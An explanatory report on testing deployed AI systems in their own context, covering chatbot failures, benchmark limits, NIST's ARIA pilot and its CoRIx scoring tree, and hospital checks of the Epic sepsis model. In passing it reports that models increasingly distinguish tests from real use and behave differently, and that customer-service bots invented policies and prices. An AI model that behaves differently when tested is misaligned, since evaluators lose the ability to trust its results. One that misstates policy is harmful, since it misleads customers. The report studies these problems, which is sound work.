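# How safety evaluation of deployed AI systems in their own context of use could become routine across companies

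## What it means to test an AI system where it is used

Safety evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) measures how an AI product behaves, and what happens to the people who use it, to judge the risk of harm. Most published safety tests examine a model, the trained component (such as a large language model) that turns an input into text, a score or a prediction. People usually encounter a model as part of an AI system, or application, which is the finished product that a company makes from one or more models by adding data, instructions, filters, tools and an interface. The developer builds the model or the system, and the deployer puts it to use with its own staff, customers or patients. One company can do both, but a shop or a hospital will often buy its system from a vendor, which may rent the model from another company.

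Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. A vendor picks a language model with excellent scores on public tests, connects it to the shop's help pages, writes some instructions about tone and puts it on the website. A customer asks whether she can return opened headphones after six weeks. The shop only accepts unopened goods within thirty days, but the chatbot politely tells her she has sixty days and links to a form. The model's public test scores were accurate, but none of the test questions were about this shop's refunds.

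Something very similar happened at Air Canada in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, consulted the chatbot on the airline's website and read that passengers could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the ruling is evidence about who is liable for a wrong reply, not about language models in particular.

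More recent products have failed in the same way. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reported that the support bot for Cursor, a coding tool, answered a question about login trouble with an invented company policy. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) described a toilet-paper company whose AI agent confirmed a doubled subscription price that was actually a typing error in an email. The company shut the agent down and only then looked for the cause.

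### Defining the test

A deployment context is the users, tasks, rules and surroundings in which a system operates, including the organisation itself. A context-specific evaluation tests a system against the risks, users and conditions of one deployment context to inform a decision about that deployment. This purpose is easy to neglect. A shop that tests its chatbot has only taken a measurement if no result could delay the launch or narrow what the chatbot does.

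The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University similarly distinguishes model safety evaluations, which assess only a model's outputs, from contextual ones, which assess effects on users' behaviour, on decisions and on connected systems. Most of its examples involve malicious users. A shop has some malicious users, but its ordinary customers are the larger concern.

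A test of the refund chatbot could be modest. The shop collects several hundred real questions from last year's emails, including angry and misspelled ones, and runs them through the finished chatbot while it is connected to the live policy pages. Staff who handle refunds check each answer against the written policy. They count errors that cost the customer money separately from errors that cost the shop money. Before anyone sees a result, the manager writes down the error rate that would stop the launch.

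Deciding what to measure is often harder than measuring it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a procedure for this step. Its example is a publicly owned rail operator considering a hiring tool that ranks applicants and lets personnel staff query the results through a chatbot. The evaluators begin with interviews, workshops and documents, and record people's worries in their own words: whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff will lose skills, and whether blame will shift to frontline workers. They turn each worry into a construct, meaning a defined property that somebody can observe, such as productivity, over-reliance or accountability. Then they describe how the system could plausibly produce the outcome. A ranking tool influences a reviewer through both its scores and the order in which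 applications appear, and a reviewer short of time may just take the top few. Finally, they separate the open questions that outputs alone can answer from those that require watching the tool in use. They put all of this into a short brief before choosing any metric. Because the rail operator is a worked example rather than a trial, the paper offers no evidence on what the procedure costs or whether it improves decisions.

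Any such test can be judged on its construct validity and its external validity, two terms from measurement theory. Construct validity is how well a test measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks, notes that a high score on an intelligence benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. Similarly, a test that counts how often a model refuses abusive requests may be labelled "safety", but it does not measure invented refunds. External validity is how well a result holds outside the conditions of the test. The shop's own test could have good construct validity but lack external validity if it used questions from a quiet March and the chatbot then had to handle the returns rush after Christmas.

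Testers have several methods to choose from. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, catalogue more than a dozen ways of analysing AI risk, along with others for managing it. These five matter most for finished systems:

| Method | What it involves | With the refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing models | The vendor compares three models on a public question set |
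| Red teaming | People or programs deliberately try to make the system fail | Testers pose as customers and press for refunds that the policy forbids |
| Field testing | Ordinary users work with the system under realistic conditions | One customer in fifty gets the chatbot for two weeks, and staff read every conversation |
| Audit | A check of a system or a company's practices against stated criteria, ending in a finding | A reviewer compares sample answers and the shop's test records with written requirements |
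| Post-deployment monitoring | Continued measurement of behaviour and effects after release | Staff track wrong answers and complaints every week |

It also matters who does the testing. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product, as when the vendor tests the chatbot it sells. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines a supplier's product, as when the shop tries the chatbot before signing the contract. In a third-party assessment, an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system examines it. Third parties usually need to be paid, and if the company under examination pays them, their independence is a matter of degree. Accreditation, the formal recognition that a testing or auditing body is competent, addresses the tester's skill more directly than its incentives.

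### The three-layer framework

Safety engineers long ago stopped assuming that a complex installation is safe because each of its parts passed inspection. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), applies the same idea, that safety depends on context, to generative AI. Its framework has three layers, each of which adds context to the one before.

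The first layer is capability, or what the system and its technical components do when testers examine them in isolation. The second is human interaction, or what happens when particular people use the system for their own ends. The third is systemic impact, which covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only at scale. In the paper's example, misinformation, a capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. Whether a reader believes one depends on the reader and on how the application presents it, and whether public trust in the media suffers depends on things like the presence of fact-checking institutions. For the refund chatbot, the layers would cover the rate of wrong answers, the number of customers who act on them, and perhaps the effect on consumer trust if every shop installed the same product.

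Weidinger and her co-authors called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for general readers, reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations the team found were at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. Those figures date from October 2023 and cover only the evaluations that the team and its reviewers knew of, but the imbalance has lasted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous and lists the poor translation of test results to real-world settings among the field's persistent difficulties.

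### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

Part of the trouble is that a deployed system receives different inputs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% evaluate only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. Fixed data sets account for 89%, and 68% rely on isolated single exchanges, whereas a customer with a grievance writes back. Even where a benchmark asks the right questions, it asks them in the wrong proportions. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

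calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with prevalence figures from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of two kinds of test requests: 97.8% of those about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Self-harm requests make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries and hateful or toxic ones about 14 in 10,000. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of requests the model did not refuse gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful or toxic ones per 100,000 queries. A refund chatbot would have a different mix, with very few requests of either kind and many questions about the status of refunds.

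The parts that a vendor adds to a model can cause failures that testing the model alone would not catch. Olive, an assistant at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling shoppers about its "mother". The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) explains that the remarks appear to have come from scripts that staff had written years earlier, not from the language model. It also suggests that the assistant gave wrong prices because of a weak link between the model and live price data.

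Adding documents is the most common change of this kind, and the refund chatbot depends on it. Software searches the company's files and pastes relevant passages into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This usually makes answers more accurate. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five small open models harmful questions with and without such documents. All five gave unsafe answers more often when a document contained the harmful information, even though every document came from Wikipedia. When the documents were only on the same topic, the effect varied by model. The models behaved most safely with irrelevant documents, so longer input cannot fully explain the increase in unsafe answers.

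Users make the largest difference in the evidence so far. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. When the researchers gave the models the full written scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group.

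The transcripts suggest two problems. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users also often left the right condition out of their final answer even when a model had mentioned it. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%. Simulated participants did better than the human ones, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind those of late 2026, which may be better at drawing out missing details, so the gap between exam scores and users' scores may be different today. But exam questions still include all the relevant details, which are missing from a customer message like "it broke, can i get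 my money back".

Most safety benchmarks also don't measure how serious a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed reduce safety to a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. To show what is missing, they convert one benchmark result into an estimated yearly cost. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time on a test that tries to extract copyrighted text. They multiply that rate by the share of real queries that look like such attempts (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of about 31,600 dollars. The result is roughly 10,000 dollars a year. The estimate is crude, and they present it as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but four of its five factors come from outside the benchmark, and a different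 deployer would have to find its own value for each of them.

Deployments also change. The shop shortens its returns period, the vendor swaps in a newer model, and customers learn which phrasings get results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, argues that evaluators of a deployed system should ask which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions. A score from March supports a claim about the policy pages as they stood in March. A newer problem, which Bengio and colleagues point out, is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, which weakens any test that looks like a test.

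### What benchmark developers do themselves

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five developers of safety benchmarks about safety evaluation. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. The industry participants said that safety evaluations inform consequential decisions at their companies, but the evaluations of deployed systems they described do not use published benchmarks. These participants rely on red teaming, logs of user activity and user feedback, and they continually revise the combination. If published benchmarks predicted behaviour in deployment, the people who write them would presumably use them for that purpose.

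The interviews also suggest why the public tests become outdated. One participant had released a benchmark on a popular sharing site, presented it at a conference, and never found out whether anybody had adopted it. Without that feedback, he saw little reason to keep it current. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The fifth gives each of his data sets an expiry date because he worries that published questions quickly end up in new models' training data.

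Five interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and social media, and relied on what participants said about their work without observing it. Their interviewees also build tests for a living, which most deployers do not. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues reported similar findings in an earlier and somewhat larger study, *More than Marketing?* (2024). They interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States and found that people in product and policy work often considered benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, and that some built internal tests instead. Neither study could show that internal tests are better than benchmarks. Companies rarely share these tests, which Li and colleagues raise as a concern.

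### The case for general tests

That secrecy is one good argument for public benchmarks, which let outsiders rerun the questions and dispute the scoring. Once the questions are written, testing another model takes little more than computing time, and every model gets the same questions. A company with no testing staff can quickly look up a score. Hardy and colleagues found that practitioners were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, and that the scores worked best as a veto, because a low score could stop a deployment but a high one did not guarantee it.

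General results carry over to some extent. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that adding documents introduced new unsafe answers but mostly preserved the safety ranking of models, so the safest model without documents would probably be the safest with them. The top of the ranking also held in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, but the lower ranks were less dependable. The model that ranked third of five without documents was the least safe when the documents contained the harmful answer.

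Contextual tests have weaknesses that benchmarks avoid. CSET notes that they involve human factors that nobody can fully standardise, such as a tester's expertise or mood. It cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model. Results from one hospital or shop are hard to compare with those from another. A company that writes its own private test can also unintentionally write one that it will pass. It seems reasonable, then, for the shop to use public scores to choose a model and run its own test before customers use the finished chatbot. The second step is the one that costs money and needs people who know the business.

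Weidinger and Isaac proposed that whoever is best placed should run each kind of test, with model developers testing capability, application developers and public authorities testing effects on users, and wider public bodies testing effects on society. But being well placed to run a test doesn't give anyone a reason to run it. The laboratory that trained the model never sees the shop's refund policy. The vendor may sell the same chatbot to hundreds of shops and would have to test it against each one's rules. The shop knows its rules but may employ nobody who has ever designed a test, and the 812 dollars Air Canada had to pay would buy very little of a specialist's time. Governments have tried to supply methods and partners, through a pilot in which the US standards agency NIST tested applications at three levels and through Singapore's programme pairing companies with outside testers. Who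 would have to do what for such testing to become routine, and what reason would they have to do it?

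## The NIST pilot that tested applications at three levels

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods for industry, has tried to build a test of finished applications that others could reuse. It launched the research programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in spring 2024 and ran the first phase of a pilot, ARIA 0.1, that October. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The organisations gave NIST access to the applications. According to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), NIST supplied the testing infrastructure, recruited the testers, wrote the scripts, provided the annotators and calculated the scores.

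### Scenarios, testers and labels

NIST wrote three harmless scenarios, each a stand-in for a more serious risk, rather than asking anyone to extract real secrets or dangerous instructions. The organisations submitted applications that fit one or more of the scenarios.

| Scenario | What the user wants | What the application must not do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | To learn about a series without learning the plot | Reveal twists or endings | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
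| Meal Planner | A meal or recipe that fits a diet | Suggest forbidden ingredients | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | A travel plan | Present invented travel information as fact | Confident false statements |

In the pilot, a guardrail is a rule about what an application may and may not tell the user, and an application can break it by saying too much or too little. NIST (2025) told its testers that the TV application fails if it gives away an ending or refuses to name other shows with the same actors. An application therefore cannot earn a good score by refusing everything. A refund chatbot that answered every question with "please contact our team" would also fail.

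Some stand-ins are better than others. Withholding a plot twist is at least similar to withholding a customer's address, since in both cases the application has information that it should not give this user. The link between respecting a nut allergy and avoiding harmful bias is much weaker. An application could handle every diet correctly, and so score well on Meal Planner, while still giving worse advice to some groups of people.

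NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) required every application to go through three levels of testing. In model testing, which covers the whole application despite its name, an engineer runs a fixed script to confirm that the application does what its developer claims. The Meal Planner script has eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The engineer asks for a vegetarian version, one for somebody with coeliac disease, one for under 50 dollars and, more worryingly, "the more raw, the better". Pathfinder has five prompts, including one about travelling to Baltimore with a friend in a wheelchair, and TV Spoilers has three.

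In red teaming, people try to break the application's guardrails. NIST suggested, for instance, that they get the travel application to invent a landmark or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people use the application roughly as they would at home. Each tester started with a free conversation on any topic, then planned a meal around their diet or a trip to suit their preferences, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the NIST team's paper on its scoring method, reports that the published scores are based on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

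Seven annotators then answered set questions about 508 dialogues, making 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 were about risk, including whether the application had violated a guardrail, and 391 were about how useful the answers were. The rest covered the content, the course of the conversation and how the application came across, such as whether it seemed confident or persuasive. The testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, said whether they trusted the application and estimated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed.

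Deciding what counted as a violation was difficult. Annotators initially recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations. They could not tell in another 111 cases, and in 223 they made no decision because of their answer to an earlier question. NIST then calibrated the labels, which generally means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way, and ended up with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Among the clear answers, the violation rate fell from 29% to 18%. The calibrated set is much smaller, so the annotators did not necessarily change their minds about the same conversations. Still, a company with a 20% limit would have stopped the launch based on the original labels and gone ahead based on the calibrated ones.

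### How the scoring tree works

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). It converts every answer to a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and arranges the numbers in a tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and one step up, each question has a score that summarises its answers. Within each level of testing, the annotators' questions form one group and the testers' questions another, and the two groups combine into a score for that level. The three level scores then combine into an overall score. A reader can trace a high overall score back down the tree to the questions that produced it.

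Greenberg and colleagues give the rules for combining. The overall score is the maximum of the three level scores, and each level score is a mean. Below that, NIST uses means, with medians in parts of the field-testing branch. The published Meal Planner figures fit these rules. Model testing has no questionnaire, so its score is the mean of five annotators' questions, on basic functioning (9.00), response quality (7.00), guardrail violations (5.33), out-of-date information (4.24) and user dissatisfaction (5.95):

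model testing = (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) ÷ 5 = 6.30

In red teaming, eight annotators' questions average 3.74 and two questions to the red teamers average 3.05, which gives 3.39 for the level. In field testing, seven annotators' questions average 3.56. The five questions to field testers scored 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59. Their mean would be 2.46, but the published figure is the median, 2.03. Averaging 3.56 and 2.03 gives 2.80. The last step is:

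overall = max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30

Taking the mean of the three levels' scores instead of the maximum would have given an overall score of 4.16. A maximum makes sense for safety because good results at two levels cannot cancel out a bad result at the third. But adding a level of testing can never lower the overall score and may raise it, so a company that wanted to look safe would have a reason to test at fewer levels. NIST avoided this by making all three levels compulsory.

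The overall score also covers less than its name suggests. NIST planned for the index to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness, according to *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, its presentation for prospective participants. The pilot scored only one, "valid and reliable", which is roughly whether the application does its job and keeps doing it. In red teaming, annotators answer eight questions that count equally. One is about guardrail violations and another is about unnatural dialogue, so an allergen in a recipe counts no more than a stilted reply. NIST intends to explore giving the questions different weights.

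### When the levels disagree

NIST published scores for three of the combinations of application and task:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing the applications is meaningless because each did a different task. Comparing the levels within one application is more informative. Pathfinder's overall score came from red teaming, TV Spoilers' from field testing and Meal Planner's from model testing. An organisation that ran only the scripted model tests would have scored Pathfinder at 0.72 and TV Spoilers at 2.29, and would have missed most of what the human testers found.

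Pathfinder did very well on the scripted test and worst with people who were trying to break it. How much this result should concern a deployer depends on its users. A travel agency's customers gain nothing by tricking the application into inventing a landmark, but a shop's customers could get money out of a refund chatbot by tricking it.

Field testers gave the TV Spoilers application the best possible score, 0.0, on whether it had revealed spoilers, but only 5.00, the middle of the scale, on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. The application may have avoided spoilers partly by saying too little. Testers may also have missed some spoilers, since people who haven't seen a series don't always recognise them, and annotators did record some guardrail violations in the same field tests. A deployer would have to read the conversations to find out, and each problem would need a different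 fix.

Meal Planner scored badly on the scripted prompts, but its users were fairly happy. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted and field-testing conversations, and their scores averaged 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing, where higher is worse. If users missing problems were the whole explanation, the annotators should have found the field conversations about as bad as the scripted ones. So most of the gap probably comes from the script or from how the application handled it. Several of the scripted prompts begin with phrases like "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which would be confusing if the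 application received each prompt without the preceding conversation.

A deployer who accepted that explanation would rewrite the script before paying anyone to rebuild the application. But a script can make sure that somebody asks about coeliac disease, while a group of 19 people planning their own dinners may include nobody who has it.

### How uncertain the scores are

The published scores have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models. They also caution that Meal Planner's high model-testing scores come from small samples and feed directly up the tree into the overall score.

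Scripted tests and human tests are uncertain for different reasons. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but a company can rerun a script hundreds of times at little cost and measure how much the answers vary. Rerunning it does nothing about the choice of prompts, however, and the three TV prompts are all about *Friends*. With human testers, much of the variation is between people, and every additional person costs money. Several conversations with one person also provide less information than the same number with different people. If testers have m conversations each, n in total, and the results from any one person have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about this many independent conversations:

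effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 19 customers each try the refund chatbot three times, and the correlation between the same customer's conversations is 0.5. Their 57 conversations then give only about as much information as half that number of independent ones. Disagreement among the annotators adds more uncertainty. Automated graders would add errors of another kind, but people produced all the labels behind NIST's scores. Singapore's programme, which pairs companies with outside testers, did have to deal with automated graders.

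The way the tree combines scores also affects the result. If an application's true score were 3.0 at all three levels, and each measurement had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum of the three measurements would average about 3.85, because it always comes from the level with the highest error. Medians can also shift the result. If NIST had taken the mean of the five field-tester questions for TV Spoilers, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, not 4.29. Red teaming would then have had the highest score of the three levels, and the overall score would have been 3.55.

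Some of the questions may not be measuring the applications. In field testing, annotators scored the three applications 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information, and in red teaming all three scored 4.69. Applications with different models and tasks would rarely match this closely. The scores probably reflect the question's wording or the small number of labels (65 about content in the whole pilot) more than what the applications did.

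Greenberg and colleagues are working on ways to add uncertainty estimates to the tree. One candidate is bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new random sample from the recorded results, recalculates every score and measures how much the scores vary. This would show whether Meal Planner's 6.30 depends on one or two bad answers, but not how the application would respond to prompts that weren't in the test.

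### Deciding what to measure before testing

NIST decided which annotation and questionnaire items counted towards "valid and reliable" only after the testing was over, which was another weakness of the pilot that more testers would not have fixed. NIST calls this matching of items to concepts a crosswalk, and notes that future evaluations can do it at the design stage. Evaluators who leave it until after testing may find that nobody asked a question they need, or may unintentionally pick the items that give the most convenient answer.

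Context specification, the procedure that Holmes and colleagues illustrated with a rail operator's hiring tool, instead starts with people's concerns and turns them into things to measure before anybody chooses a test. Reva Schwartz, a co-author, led ARIA at NIST. Holmes and colleagues argue that evaluators who skip this step tend to credit or blame the model for effects that come from workloads or incentives. They also expect such evaluators to rely on scores that look rigorous but no longer reflect what people in the organisation care about.

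Suppose a supermarket wanted to offer a real meal planner. A parent worries that it will forget a child's nut allergy halfway through a long conversation. To measure whether the application sticks to a stated restriction, the supermarket would need to run long scripted conversations and record the share of recipes containing nuts after ten messages. A store manager worries that shoppers will trust the application and stop reading labels. To measure this over-reliance, the supermarket would need to observe how often real shoppers check the packet, which no transcript would contain. The closest question in NIST's questionnaire is how likely testers are to cook the recommended meal, but people don't always do what they predict.

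The written brief for the rail operator lists how often staff overrule the tool's ranking and in which direction, whether they read the chatbot's summary before or after the application itself, and whether anybody records the overrides. The last item is easy to overlook, but the operator needs to know about it before the trial begins, because evaluators cannot count overrides later if the software keeps no record of them.

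Holmes and colleagues expect language models to help by summarising policies and suggesting concerns, but they think learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to staff. The procedure also depends on documents such as process maps and incident logs, which are often incomplete, and on skills that many organisations lack.

### Has anyone adopted it?

ARIA 0.1 was a research exercise. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using it for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, and the agency does not set thresholds in its evaluations, so a score of 6.30 is neither a pass nor a fail. The trade article *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said one number is often insufficient to describe performance. It also reports that later versions would let agencies or industries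 adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance. The lack of a pass mark probably made it easier to find volunteers. It also meant that participants could not use a good score as a certificate and did not have to change anything after a bad one.

NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an early overview of the programme, announced evaluations in various domains, but the pilot covered only television, meals and travel. The pilot also reveals little about what a company would pay, because NIST handled recruitment, annotation and scoring. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged in the design document that this kind of contextual work is slow and difficult to scale. They planned to start with entirely manual annotation and make it less demanding over time.

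NIST has since begun helping organisations run their own tests. In September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people planning one themselves. A month earlier the agency had released a draft of a broader method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method's four stages begin with an organisation's objectives and end with a customised set of tests that produce data on the concepts the organisation cares about. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

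As of early December 2026, no company appears to have said publicly that it has adopted the ARIA approach. The manual is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge the approach by its adoption. The method is free, but a company using it would have to find and pay for the testers and annotators that NIST provided in the pilot.

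## Hospitals that check predictive tools on their own patients

To see how applications behave in use, NIST had to recruit testers and invent tasks for them. A hospital already has real patients, whose records eventually show whether a predictive tool was right. Comparing the tool's predictions with those records is one of the cheaper kinds of context-specific evaluation. The best-documented case is a tool that warns staff about sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

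The Epic Sepsis Model is a predictive tool from Epic Systems, which also makes the record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. Although it is called a model, hospitals receive it as a finished system. It reads the patient's record, calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

### The test at Michigan

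Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it by June 2021, when Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals, in which 2,552 patients (7%) developed sepsis.

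The usual measure for such a tool is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, while Singh's team found 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the stays divided like this:

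| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 it flagged correctly, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

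Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. It also pointed out that the tool would probably have found those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic also objected that the researchers had not calibrated the tool for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

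A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed more cases. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the objection about the threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. The objection about definitions is better, and Singh largely agreed with it. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

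### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Epic had identified sepsis cases partly from billing codes. Billing practices vary between hospitals and between departments within a hospital, so a tool that learns from billing codes partly learns the practices of the places that supplied the data. Michigan used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

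Timing affects test results even more. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adult patients, in which researchers calculated how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without. The figure was 87% using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before anybody had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics because they suspect an infection, and the tool reads those orders in the patient's record. The researchers suspect that the tool was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion.

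A hospital that tested the tool on whole stays would have got an excellent score with poor construct validity. The hospital wanted to know whether the tool gives useful warning, but the score would have measured how well it identifies patients with sepsis, including those whom staff were already treating. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found the same weakness in two county emergency departments, where the tool caught 14.7% of cases and the median warning time was zero minutes.

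Patients differ between hospitals too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the tool did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. One likely explanation is that very sick patients have abnormal heart rates and blood tests for many reasons, so sepsis is harder to pick out.

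### How rare conditions produce false alerts

Even if a tool were equally accurate at every hospital, its alerts would not be equally useful. Suppose its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert) and its specificity (the share of patients without it who don't) are both 80%. At a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 80 of the 100 people who have it in a group of 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and so do 180 of the 900 who don't. So 80 of the 260 alerts are right, or about 31%.

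At a hospital where only 2% have the condition, the tool correctly flags 16 of the 20 patients who have it and wrongly flags 196 of the 980 who don't. Only 7.5% of the alerts are right. Writing p for the share of patients with the condition, the general rule is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Nurses at the second hospital would see about twelve false alerts for every correct one, and might reasonably start ignoring them.

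Real hospitals don't hold accuracy constant, however, as tests of Epic's second version show. The company began work on it in February 2021, a few months before Singh's study came out, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now tune the tool on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases:

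| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
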